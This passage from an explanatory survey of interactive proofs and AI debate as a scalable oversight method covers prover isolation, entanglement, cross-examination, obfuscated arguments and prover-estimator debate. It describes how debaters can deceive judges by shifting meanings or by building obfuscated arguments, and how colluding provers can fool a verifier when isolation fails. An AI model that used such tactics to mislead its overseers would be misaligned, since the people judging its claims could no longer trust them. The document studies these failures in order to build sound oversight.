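A leak to Carol can do just as much damage. She only needs to know one variable that the verifier didn't ask Dan about, because she can safely change that one. This is less than one bit of information. Babai and colleagues note that even the timing of messages could convey information, and that the verifier can prevent this by fixing in advance when each message goes out and to whom.

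### Playing many games at once

Playing 109 games one after another takes 109 rounds. Sending all the questions together would take only one round, but Carol would then see all 109 clauses before answering, so her answer in one game could depend on her questions in the others.

In an early version of their paper, Fortnow and colleagues assumed that this made no difference. They later found the error, withdrew two claims that relied on it, and published a counterexample. In the counterexample, the verifier sends each prover a random bit. A prover that receives 1 must reply 1, while one that receives 0 may reply 0 or 1. The provers win if their replies differ. They can win a single game at most half the time, for example if each repeats the bit it received.

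In two simultaneous games, the provers can win both with probability 3/8, more than the 1/4 one might expect. Each prover replies 0 in both games if it received two zeros, and otherwise replies 1 in both. They win both games whenever exactly one of them received two zeros, which happens with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. They win each game less often than before, but they always win or lose the two together.

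For some games, the chance of winning two simultaneous copies is no lower than the chance of winning one, according to the survey *Communication for Generating Correlation* (2019). But Ran Raz proved in the 1990s that the chance of winning every copy falls exponentially as the number of copies grows, for any one-round game that two isolated provers cannot win with certainty. How fast it falls depends on their best chance in a single game and on how many different answers they can give, but not on the number of possible questions. This matters for NEXP, where the verifier may choose among exponentially many questions but receives short answers.

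Raz's theorem doesn't guarantee that the provers' chance of success falls as fast in simultaneous play as in sequential play. If provers fail a single game with probability at least *ε*, each game played in sequence multiplies their chance of success by at most 1 − *ε*. Theorists hoped for a similar rate in simultaneous play, but Raz found games that don't achieve it, as *No Strong Parallel Repetition with Entangled and Non-signaling Provers* (2009) recounts. In those games the factor is closer to 1 − *ε*². With *ε* = 1/24, a factor of exactly 1 − *ε*² would mean about 2,650 copies instead of 109.

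In a "unique" game, each answer from Carol leaves exactly one winning answer for Dan. The Unique Games Conjecture is that distinguishing games Carol and Dan can almost always win from games they almost always lose is as hard as any problem in NP. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture in October 2026, with a certificate from the proof checker Lean.

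### Degrees of isolation

Provers can be incompletely isolated in several ways, some of which don't harm the verifier. The CHSH game, named after the physicists John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, distinguishes the harmless ways from the harmful ones. The verifier sends the provers, Carol and Dan, one random bit each, and each replies with a bit. Their replies must match unless both received 1, in which case they must differ.

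**Shared plans and shared randomness.** If Carol and Dan settle their replies in advance, they win at most 75% of the time. To win on all three question pairs that call for a match, they must always give the same reply, and they then lose when both receive 1. Always replying 0 achieves the 75%. Using shared dice to choose among plans doesn't help, since their winning rate is then an average over plans that each win at most 75%. The same reasoning keeps the clause-and-variable game at 23/24. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard definition, which allows shared planning. A prover's messages may depend only on the claim, the agreed strategy and its own conversation with the verifier. MIP = NEXP therefore covers provers that reason identically, as copies of one model might, if each sees only its own questions.

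**Entanglement.** In quantum physics, two entangled particles can give correlated results when measured far apart, although neither result carries a message. Suppose Carol and Dan each hold one particle of an entangled pair and choose the angle at which they measure it according to the question they receive. With well-chosen angles, they win CHSH with probability cos²(22.5°), about 85%, whatever the questions are.

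In other games, entangled provers can always fool the verifier. Ito, Kobayashi and Matsumoto (2009) use the magic square, a three-by-three grid of zeros and ones in which every row must have an even sum and every column an odd one. No such grid exists, since the rows would make the total even and the columns odd. The verifier asks Carol for the three entries of a random row or column, and Dan for one of those entries. Provers with only a shared plan win at most 17/18 of the time, by the same argument as in the clause-and-variable game. Provers with two pairs of entangled particles always win, so repeating the game never exposes them.

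In 2020, Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved that letting the provers share entanglement expands the class of problems the verifier can check, though one might expect it to shrink the class. The expanded class is all of RE, which includes the problem of whether a program ever stops, and theorists write the result as MIP* = RE. Honest provers can use entanglement too, and the verifier can use games like CHSH to check how they measure their particles, because only certain measurements reach the highest winning rate. The verifier can then have the provers draw their own random questions from the particles, including questions far too long for it to write out.

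Until the summer of 2026, it was not known whether entangled provers' chance of winning every copy of a simultaneously repeated game falls exponentially with the number of copies. Yuen had proved in 2016 that it falls at least polynomially, and in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he describes learning that an OpenAI model had proved an exponential fall. MathWorld gives the bound for *n* copies as exp(−*c* · *ε*¹³ · *n* / (*ε* + ln *M*)), where *c* is a constant, *ε* is the provers' smallest chance of failing a single game and *M* is the number of possible pairs of answers. If *ε* is 1/24, *ε*¹³ is about 10⁻¹⁸, so the bound would require an enormous number of copies to guarantee that the provers rarely win them all, though a smaller exponent than 13 may be possible.

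Theorists also study imaginary provers whose answers can be correlated in any way that carries no message between them, including ways that physics doesn't allow. These provers are called non-signalling because the probabilities of Carol's answers don't depend on Dan's question, and the probabilities of his don't depend on hers. They can win CHSH every time. Each answer on its own is as random as a fair coin flip, but the two always match or differ as the rules require.

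They also always win the clause-and-variable game. For the clause "*x* or *y* or *z*", Carol answers "true, false, false" or "false, true, true", each half the time, and Dan's value always matches hers. Both settings satisfy the clause, and every other clause also has a pair of opposite settings that satisfy it. Dan says "true" half the time whatever the clause, so he learns nothing about it, but his answers don't come from a fixed table.

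The verifier can still gain something from such provers. Ito and colleagues take a many-round conversation with one prover and split it between two provers in a single round. Carol receives the questions for all the rounds at once. Dan receives only the questions up to a randomly chosen round, and his answers must match Carol's for those rounds.

The sumcheck example with the polynomial *x*₁·*x*₂ + *x*₃ shows why this works. A liar who knew in advance that the first draw was 5 could hide a false total behind the line 45*X* + 78. Carol has this knowledge because she receives the draws 5 and 20 together. But if the verifier stops Dan at the first round, he sees no draws and has no reason to choose that line, so Carol has to answer the first round as if she didn't know what came next. *Oracularization and Two-Prover One-Round Interactive Proofs against Nonlocal Strategies* (2008) bounds the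 chance of cheating by 1 − (1 − *w*)/(3*r*), where *r* is the number of rounds in the original conversation and *w* is the best chance of cheating in it. For the three-round example, where *w* is about 3.1%, the bound is 89%, and 41 runs in sequence bring it below 1%.

Two non-signalling provers can therefore prove anything in PSPACE in one round, and Tsuyoshi Ito showed in *Polynomial-Space Approximation of No-Signaling Provers* (2009) that they can prove nothing more. Yael Kalai, Ran Raz and Ron Rothblum later showed that polynomially many non-signalling provers can prove anything in EXP, which is the most that any number of them can prove. If EXP and NEXP differ, the verifier can no longer check everything in NEXP, but a protocol that is sound against non-signalling provers only has to stop messages between them, without also ruling out strange correlations.

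**Open communication.** If Carol and Dan can talk freely during the game, they can act as a single prover. They win all three games every time, and the verifier can again decide only problems in AM with a fixed number of rounds, or in PSPACE with polynomially many.

| What Carol and Dan share | CHSH | Magic square | Problems they can prove in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan and random numbers | 75% | 94.4% | NEXP |
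| Entangled particles as well | 85.4% | 100% | RE |
| Any correlation that carries no message | 100% | 100% | PSPACE |
| Messages during the game | 100% | 100% | AM |

The winning rates rise as isolation weakens, but the classes don't consistently shrink. Extra correlation gives dishonest provers more ways to cheat and honest provers more ways to prove a true claim, and which effect matters more depends on the kind of correlation. Neural networks on ordinary computers share no entangled particles, so the relevant rows for them are shared plans and messages.

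### Opposed provers with private channels

Isolation also helps when the provers are opponents. In the debates that Irving and colleagues analysed, Alice and Bob read everything the other writes. *Making Games Short* (Feige and Kilian, 1997) analyses a version in which the judge talks to each debater in private, so that each sees only its own questions and answers. The judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE if it sends each debater one question at the same time, and exactly the problems in EXP if it has polynomially many rounds. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) reviews these results and lists the power of games with any other fixed number of turns as an open question.

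| | One round | Polynomially many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed provers who see everything | Level 2 of the polynomial hierarchy | PSPACE |
| Opposed provers with private channels | PSPACE | EXP |
| Allied provers in isolation | NEXP | NEXP |

A judge can decide any problem in PSPACE with either a long public debate or a one-round private one. Deciding every problem in EXP takes a debate that is both long and private. EXP is provably larger than P, so a long private debate lets the judge decide more than it could alone. A public debate does so only if P and PSPACE differ, which is believed but unproven.

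A program may run for up to 10³⁰ steps and fill nearly as many memory cells. Its state is then far too long for Alice to write down, so the halving method from public debates fails. The question of the program's result is still in EXP, though, and a private debate can settle it.

The two kinds of debate differ in the way chess and poker do. In chess, both players see the whole board, so the best move in a position doesn't depend on how they would have played in other positions. A computer can explore one line of play at a time, reusing the same memory, which keeps public debates within PSPACE. In poker, the best way to bet on a strong hand depends on how the player would have bet on a weak one, because the opponent is trying to infer the hand from the bet. The known method for debates of this kind solves for both players' complete strategies together, in time polynomial in the number of possible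 conversations. That number is exponential, so the method places these debates within EXP.

Unlike allies, opponents also have a reason to respect the isolation. Carol and Dan both gain if she tells him her clause, whereas Alice can only help Bob beat her by telling him what the judge asked her. Isolation may therefore be easier to maintain between opponents, but only while each actually wants the other to lose.

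The judge can go further by questioning two opposed teams, each with two provers who can't confer. Joan Feigenbaum, Daphne Koller and Peter Shor showed that this lets the judge decide at least every problem that a computer could solve in exponential time with instant answers to NP questions, a class that contains NEXP. The gain depends on strict isolation within each team. Gutoski proved that if teammates are merely non-signalling, a one-round game between teams decides exactly the problems in PSPACE, the same as a game between two single provers.

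A team of isolated provers acts like a single prover who forgets, between questions, what the judge has already asked. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) observes that memory lets a prover adapt its lies from one round to the next. Human witnesses can't choose to forget, but AI developers can get this effect by questioning separate copies of a debater, as in cross-examination, or by restoring a model to a saved state. Guan and colleagues prove that restoring a single prover in this way gives the verifier the same power as questioning several isolated ones.

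## Theorems when the judge is a human: opposed provers and cross-examination

The proofs that one prover can handle PSPACE, and that two isolated provers can handle NEXP, require writing the verifier's whole check as a formula, which nobody can do for a human judge. Two provers who argue against each other can still handle all of PSPACE when a person is judging. They can also handle NEXP if separate copies of a debater answer questions without seeing one another's answers.

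### Human judgement as an oracle

Theorists model human judgement as an oracle, a function that anyone can query but nobody can inspect. For example, a researcher can ask a person whether a message is misleading, but can't write out that person's judgement as a circuit of AND and OR gates. The verifier is then a polynomial-time program that can query the oracle, and the provers can query it too.

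This breaks sumcheck at its last step, where the verifier evaluates a polynomial at a random point such as (5, 20, 50). If the formula includes a person's verdict on a message, the person can judge strings of bits such as (0, 1) or (1, 1), but not (5, 20), because it isn't a message.

The prover could fill the gap by extending the person's verdicts to a polynomial. Take messages of two bits, and let *a*₀₀, *a*₀₁, *a*₁₀ and *a*₁₁ be the verdicts on the four possible messages, with 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. The simplest polynomial that matches all four has this value at (5, 20), modulo 97:

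76*a*₀₀ + 17*a*₀₁ + 2*a*₁₀ + 3*a*₁₁

Every verdict affects the result, so the verifier can't check the prover's figure without asking the person about all four messages. With 100-bit messages, it would have to ask about 2¹⁰⁰ messages. The verifier has the same problem with isolated provers. They can commit to a polynomial, but the verifier can't tell whether it matches the person's verdict on every message.

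In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow gives evidence that the missing points cause the trouble. If the oracle also answers questions about the extended polynomial, one prover can again prove everything in PSPACE. In *Relativization*, Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues explain the failure by counting questions. A machine with polynomial memory can ask the oracle about every possible message, one after another, but a verifier only has time to ask about polynomially many. If a prover falsely claims that a person would approve of all 2¹⁰⁰ messages a system might send, and only one is bad, a verifier that samples a few thousand will almost certainly miss it. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1994) proved that, with a random oracle, there are claims of this "no exceptions" kind that one prover can't prove.

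Geoffrey Irving's relativisation heuristic follows from this: a theorem about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The rule is loose because it doesn't define exactly what counts as a non-relativising result. It also applies only where the verifier is something like a person, since designers have the code of a program and can use algebra. An exception might even be good news, because methods that don't relativise are often stronger. Relativising also isn't enough to make a theorem relevant, since the oracle represents the limits of human judgement but not those of the AI systems.

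The impossibility results are also weaker evidence about people than they may seem. Fortnow warns against using random-oracle results to infer what holds without a random oracle. Human judgement also isn't random. People tend to give similar verdicts on similar messages, which a protocol might be able to exploit. The results rule out a method that works for every possible judge, but one could still work for human judges.

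### Two opposed provers

Debate avoids the problem because the judge reads only ordinary text. In the example with 2¹⁰⁰ messages, Bob identifies the bad one, the judge reads it, and a single verdict settles the dispute.

The general proof is the same as before. Alice and Bob take turns choosing strings of bits, and the judge checks a condition on them at the end. If the condition includes a question to a person, the judge fills in the question with the chosen bits and asks it. The argument doesn't depend on how the person arrives at an answer, so it works for every oracle.

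The theorem holds only if PSPACE is defined so that the machine's questions have polynomial length. Fortnow notes that a machine with polynomial memory could ask an exponentially long question if the tape it writes the question on doesn't count as memory. Debaters couldn't write such a question down. The restriction doesn't matter with a human judge, who couldn't read a longer question.

Debate relies on the assumption that Bob wants to win. If he names a harmless message instead of the bad one, Alice wins with a false claim. The single-prover theorem doesn't need this assumption, because its soundness holds whatever the prover wants.

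Human judgement also makes the shortest debates longer to read. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob points to one faulty gate in the judge's computation. Each gate has only two inputs, so the judge reads just 33 bits for a billion gates. If the disputed step is a question to a person, somebody has to read the whole question. For a question of 1,000 bits, about the length of a long sentence, the total is about 1,031 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this protocol cross-examination, but unlike the method below, it involves no copies of a debater.

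### Why debaters needed pinning down

Cross-examination came out of debates between people. In late 2019 a team at OpenAI ran debates about physics puzzles, hoping that judges who didn't know the physics would pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that dishonest debaters repeatedly avoided being caught by changing what their words meant.

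In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but an increase would make the water spill only if it means the ice and the air together. The debater used whichever meaning suited the step under attack. With at most 250 characters per argument, the honest debater had little room to explain the switch.

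Under the new rules, a debater can pick something the opponent said earlier and ask a copy of the opponent from that moment a question of up to 200 characters. Here the debater would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. The copy has no information about which step will be attacked, so it can't choose whichever meaning helps its defense. The debater can ask about ten fresh copies the same question and show the judge only the exchange with the most useful answer.

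Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues suggested that they debate in teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has shifted his meaning, Bob's partner reads the debate up to the disputed claim and answers the same question Bob did. Alice's partner then sees both answers, and Alice's team wins if her partner can tell which came from Bob's partner. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version. A commenter pointed out that a team that expects to lose could issue a challenge and win half the time by guessing.

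A debater can be evasive in the same way when arguing about a long computation. If the computer's memory is too big to write down, the debater can only describe its state at the halfway point vaguely, and can reinterpret that description later. With cross-examination, the opponent can ask what is in a particular memory cell at a particular step. Copies of the debater answer without knowing how the debate has gone, so their most common answers fix the contents of every cell at every step. The honest debater finds a step where those contents don't follow from the ones before, and steers the debate there by repeated halving. If the dishonest debater then changes its answer about a cell, its earlier copies will usually contradict it.

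### How cross-examination reaches NEXP

In that example, anyone with enough time could run the computation and find the right contents. Problems in NEXP are harder because someone must first find a solution, which may be exponentially long.

A short program can define a formula that is far too long to write out, with up to 2¹⁰⁰ variables and 2¹⁰⁰ clauses. Given the number of a clause, the program returns that clause, such as "*x*₅ or not *x*₉₀₀ or *x*₇₁". Deciding whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause is as hard as any problem in NEXP. Alice claims that such a setting exists, and Bob denies it.

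1. Alice makes her claim, and the judge saves a copy of her as she is at that moment.
2. Bob names a clause that he says is false under her setting.
3. The judge runs the program to see which three variables are in the clause. It asks three fresh copies of Alice for one value each. A copy learns the number of its variable, but not the clause or the other copies' answers.
4. Alice wins if the three values make the clause true. Otherwise Bob wins.

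Suppose first that copies always give the same answer to the same question. A copy's answer can then depend only on the number of the variable, so Alice's possible answers form one setting of all 2¹⁰⁰ variables. She never writes it down, but it is fixed before Bob chooses a clause. If the formula has a solution, Alice can answer from it and win no matter which clause Bob names. If it has none, her setting makes at least one clause false, and Bob names one of the false clauses.

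The eight-clause formula from the clause-and-variable game shows how questioning separate copies of Alice helps the judge. The formula has three variables, and every assignment of truth values makes exactly one clause false. Suppose Alice plans to call every variable false, and Bob names the clause "*x* or *y* or *z*". If the judge asked Alice about the whole clause, she would say that *x* is true and win. If the judge instead asks three separate copies of her about one variable each, they all say "false" and she loses.

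Alice might answer at random, so the judge can ask two copies of her about each variable and rule for Bob if any pair disagrees. Bob works out the more common answer for every variable and names a clause that those answers make false. Alice's best plan is to randomise one of that clause's three variables, with each value equally likely. The two copies then agree half the time, and half of those times they agree on the value that makes the clause true. She wins at most a quarter of the time. Four tests with fresh copies reduce her chance to below 1%, and an honest Alice still passes every one.

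This assumes that the copies don't share a secret. Suppose they all use the same hidden random number to choose one of the eight settings. Their answers always agree, but Bob doesn't know which clause is false, so he picks the right one only an eighth of the time. In a formula with 2¹⁰⁰ clauses, he might almost never find it. Bob has to know how Alice's copies will answer before he chooses a clause.

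Barnes and colleagues assume that Bob knows everything Alice knows, because both debaters are copies of one model. A commenter objected that the copies might each concentrate on their own side and learn different things. Someone replied that a single network with two outputs could play both debaters. Even if Bob knows all of Alice's answers, he still has to find one false clause among 2¹⁰⁰, and debaters with limited computing power may be unable to do that, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments.

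The proof also works with a human judge. Fortnow uses formulas in which a clause can include a question to the oracle, such as "*x*₅ or not *x*₉₀₀ or a person would approve of the message spelled out by *x*₁ to *x*₂₀₀". The judge collects those 200 bits from separate copies of Alice and shows the message to the person. Every value is 0 or 1, so the proof doesn't need an extended polynomial.

Games studied long before AI debate lead to the same class, NEXP. Babai and colleagues describe one, due to Simon and Orponen, in which one player is a fixed table of answers and the other looks for a flaw in it. This game decides exactly the problems in NEXP. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, reviews a version that decides exactly the same problems, in which the player who claims "yes" forgets earlier questions and the opponent remembers everything. If both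 players remember everything the referee tells them in private, the class is only EXP, so the first player's forgetting seems to help the judge.

### What each class requires

| Class | If the verifier is a known program | If the verifier consults a human |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two opposed provers |
| NEXP | Two isolated provers, who may be allies | Two opposed provers, with cross-examination |
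| RE | Two isolated provers who share entangled particles | Two opposed provers who can point to places in a table of unlimited size |

Competition is enough for PSPACE, where both debaters can read everything. For NEXP, competition replaces the isolation between the two provers, so Alice and Bob can talk freely. But the copies of Alice still have to be kept apart, so a human judge needs both competition and isolation. The RE row is only of theoretical interest, because no computer has unlimited memory.

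The middle column is safer in that its theorems hold even if the provers conspire, while those in the right-hand column fail if the opponent prefers to let a lie pass. For example, if Bob names a clause at random out of 2¹⁰⁰, he will probably miss the false one, and separating Alice's copies won't help.

### Where consultancy fits

The power of consultancy depends on whether the judge can ask questions and on what the consultant remembers.

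| Form of consultancy | If the judge is a known program | If the judge consults a human | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One statement, no questions | NP | NP | Irving and colleagues |
| Questions to a consultant who remembers them | AM for a fixed number of rounds, PSPACE for polynomially many | Less than PSPACE for some oracles | Inference from the single-prover theorems |
| Questions to copies that don't remember | NEXP | Less than NEXP for some oracles | Inference from the theorems on isolated provers |

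Irving and colleagues place a single statement from one AI system in NP and compare it to ordinary reinforcement learning, though they don't discuss consultancy by name. The human column lists the same classes with an oracle added.

The second row treats the consultant as a single prover and the judge as a verifier. It assumes the judge's questions are unpredictable, since predictable questions would limit the judge to problems in NP.

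In the third row, a consultant that starts afresh for each question acts as a fixed table of answers, which is as useful to a verifier as isolated provers are. If the judge is a known program, questioning copies of one consultant is therefore as powerful as a debate with cross-examination. If the judge is a human, it is weaker than such a debate for some oracles, because no opposing prover points out the flaw in the consultant's answers.

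These placements assume that the consultant always argues for "yes", but in Michael and colleagues' experiments, the consultant defended a randomly chosen answer. A consultant who says that some 300 people on a social network are all friends with each other can list them, but one who says that no such group exists may have no short proof. A single statement can then help only when the consultant is assigned "yes", which is half the time. Long questioning doesn't have this weakness when the judge is a known program, because every problem in PSPACE remains in PSPACE when "yes" and "no" are swapped.

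### Ranking other proposals

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) applies the same kind of analysis to other ways of training AI systems. He assumes that the human can solve any problem in P but nothing harder unaided, and can consult the model during training. A proposal reaches a complexity class if the human has a strategy under which every optimal model answers all problems in that class correctly.

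| Proposal | How it works | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | A model copies a person's answers | P |
| Debate | Two models argue before a person | PSPACE |
| Recursive reward modelling | People grade a model with help from other models | PSPACE |
| Amplification | A model imitates a person who can put smaller questions to the model | PSPACE, later raised to EXP |
| Market making | One model predicts what a person will conclude, while another tries to change the prediction | EXP |
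| Debate with cross-examination | Debaters can also question copies of each other | NEXP |
| Amplification or market making with pointers | Messages can refer to texts of any length | R |

R is the class of problems that some program always answers correctly, however long it takes. It contains NEXP but not the halting problem, so it is smaller than RE.

The classes are lower bounds, so a proposal may be stronger than its class suggests. This proved true of amplification almost at once. In Hubinger's proof, the model passed along a computation's whole memory, so the proof covered only computations with a small memory. A commenter suggested asking only what one memory cell contains at one time. A time as large as 2¹⁰⁰ takes only about 100 binary digits to write, and the answer depends on the answers to a few similar questions about the previous step. The model can therefore handle exponentially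 long computations without writing out the whole memory.

Another commenter objected to the assumption of optimal play. The commenter argued that an optimal debater would have to solve problems outside P, which no machine people can build could do in practice. Safety arguments about optimal debaters therefore don't establish that any debater people could build is safe. Hubinger largely agreed, and replied that guarantees therefore need to hold away from the optimum too. He also notes that without optimal play, debate falls from PSPACE to NP if one counts only problems whose answers a person can verify. Another participant still found the rankings useful, comparing them to a proof that a learning algorithm eventually finds the best policy, which adds some confidence in the algorithm even if no real training run gets that far.

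Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game with cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, so training may have no stable optimum to approach. A debater's copies have to agree with one another while staying unpredictable to the opponent, who is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies and teammates lose if they choose different moves. If teammates follow a fixed rule, the other team can predict their move and beat it, but if each chooses at random, they lose two times in three just by choosing different moves.

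## Theorems when the provers have limited computing power

A debater with limited computing power can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. The proofs that debate reaches PSPACE, and NEXP with cross-examination, all assume that the honest debater can find it. Later protocols restore some guarantees, but only for arguments that are short enough to write out in full or whose conclusions still hold if a few steps are false.

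### Obfuscated arguments

The OpenAI team that added cross-examination to debate kept testing it with people and found a dishonest tactic that the new rules didn't stop. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call the result an obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false answer in which a few steps are false and neither debater knows which.

To build one, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right, but has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the subclaim supports their answer, then defend the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, they have either reached a true claim, which they can defend honestly, or made so many false assumptions that they can defend almost anything. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they had been studying, including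 the iceberg puzzle.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick a number *X* and claim that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. But in the physics debates, the obfuscated arguments looked much like honest ones.

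Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false. Bob knows that the answer is wrong, but every step looks equally plausible to him. He can only point to one at random, so he finds the false step with probability 1/1,000. Otherwise, the judge looks at a true step and rules for Alice.

The judge can't side with Bob whenever he says there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument. A few spot checks don't help much either. If the judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to have no false steps or exactly one, then checks 100 random steps and finds them all true, the probability of a false step falls only from 50% to about 47%.

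Extra rounds don't help either. If each round splits the argument in two, Bob needs ten rounds to reach a single step, and in each round he has to guess which half contains the mistake. His chance of guessing right all ten times is 1 in 1,024. Splitting the steps further would only add guesses. Repeating the whole debate with new random choices would take about 4,600 debates to give Bob a 99% chance of finding the false step at least once, which is more work than checking every step.

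Cross-examination catches debaters who change their answers, but Alice doesn't need to change hers. She can commit to all 1,000 steps at the start, and her copies will answer consistently because they don't know which step is false either.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters are limited to polynomial-time work, the judge can trust conclusions only for problems in MA. In this class, every "yes" answer has a short proof that a verifier can check in polynomial time using coin tosses. MA lies between NP and AM, far below NEXP.

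A judge could still trust two kinds of argument. One is small enough for the judge to search for a single flaw. The other is robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only if many steps are false. For example, if at least 200 of 1,000 steps had to be false for the conclusion to be wrong, 21 random checks would catch a wrong conclusion by finding a false step more than 99% of the time.

### Doubly-efficient debate

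*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) covers arguments that can be written out in full. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge does far less work than the honest debater. The simplest version works like the circuit protocol used to measure debate query complexity, with steps in place of gates. Alice writes out every step behind her answer, including each human judgement it relies on. Bob disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step, asking a person if it is a matter of judgement.

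Bob no longer has to guess, because he has time to check every step himself. The dishonest argument about RSA-2048 fails under these rules because nobody can check "there is no factor below *X*" as a single step. Alice would have to rule out the possible factors one at a time, and there are far too many to write down.

The table gives the resources needed for a computation of *T* steps, ignoring constant factors. *S* is the amount of memory the computation uses, and *l* is the length of a question to a person.

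| Version | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Questions the judge puts to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated halving, without cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | A constant number |
| Full transcript, with cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | A constant number |
| Full transcript, when people's answers vary | *K*² *T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

The last row is the main theorem. It treats each human answer as a random draw, as if a randomly chosen rater had answered the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would call it flawed. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to many raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 3/4. If Bob never objects, the debate's outcome is the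 answer Alice's computation reaches. When a step depends on chance, both debaters contribute to the random number, so neither can control it.

*K* measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in human judgement. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most 1%, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K*%. *K* can be as large as *T*, because small shifts across many steps can add up. For a million steps, a *K* of 1,000 would eliminate the savings, since *K*² would also be a million.

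In this version, an honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that figure. If *K* is constant, the number of human answers doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but with *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol still require about 20 million answers on the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used the proof checker Lean to check a version of the theorem with different constants.

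Alice may find her solution however she likes, but she must be able to justify it in steps that a person with enough time could check from beginning to end. A programmer, for example, would have to document how and why every part of the code works and be able to answer every plausible criticism. The theorem doesn't cover cases where an AI system reaches an answer quickly using concepts that people don't have, but a justification people could follow would be too long for it to write. It also assumes that both debaters can predict human judgements accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues say may overestimate their abilities.

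### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) returns to debates that examine only one branch of a long argument. In this version, Bob has the easier job of estimating how likely each part of the argument is to be true, instead of finding the mistake.

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives the probability that the claim in question is true.
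2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether earlier ones are true.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Each round's score depends on the difference between Bob's earlier probability for a claim and the one his new estimates imply. Alice gains in proportion to the difference if she correctly said whether his earlier probability was too high or too low, and loses in proportion if she got the direction wrong. In the last round, a person's verdict replaces the implied probability. Alice also earns a small reward at the start to the extent that Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. The game is zero-sum. The stakes grow by a fixed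 factor each round, so an honest Alice who exposes Bob late in the debate makes up for what she lost earlier.

In the example with one false step out of 1,000, Bob can say that Alice's answer is certainly wrong and that exactly one step is false, equally likely to be any of them. He therefore gives each step a 99.9% probability of being true. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. If she picks a step at random and says that Bob has rated it too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one, for an average gain of zero. She can gain on average only if she knows something about the false step that Bob's estimates leave out.

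By the general theorem, for any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob can produce probabilities that she can't, on average, tell from the truth. He needs more computing power than Alice, but not vastly more. His work is proportional to *q* · 2³*ᑫ* · *n* · *d*²/*η*², where *q* is the number of subclaims per round, *n* is the length of the question, *d* is the number of rounds and *η* is the margin of error in Alice's reward. The factor 2³*ᑫ* is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice would have to spread her 1,000 steps over several rounds.

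The proof shows that such a Bob exists but doesn't give a way to find him. It builds his strategy by correcting it repeatedly, and each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has. Developers would have to hope that training finds a similar strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, because the guarantee assumes that he has adapted to her current strategy.

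### Stability

A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a correct argument. Suppose all 1,000 of Alice's steps are true. Bob again says that her answer is certainly wrong and gives each step a 99.9% probability of being true. He is completely wrong about the answer but only 0.001 off on any step, so Alice earns 0.001, hardly more than the zero she would average with an obfuscated lie.

To rule this out, the honest Alice's argument has to be stable. The July 2026 revision of the paper, which reports an error in the earlier preprint's main theorem, measures stability with a number *ρ*. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most *ε*, the probability that his estimates imply for the main claim must be off by at most *ρε*. This has to hold even if he says the subclaims are likely to fail together.

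| Argument | Smallest *ρ* |
|---|---|
| 1,000 true steps, all of them necessary | 1,000 |
| A majority vote among 99 pieces of evidence, 50 of them in favour | 50 |
| A majority vote among 99 pieces of evidence, 66 of them in favour | 3.9 |
| A majority vote among nine pieces of evidence, all in favour | 1.8 |

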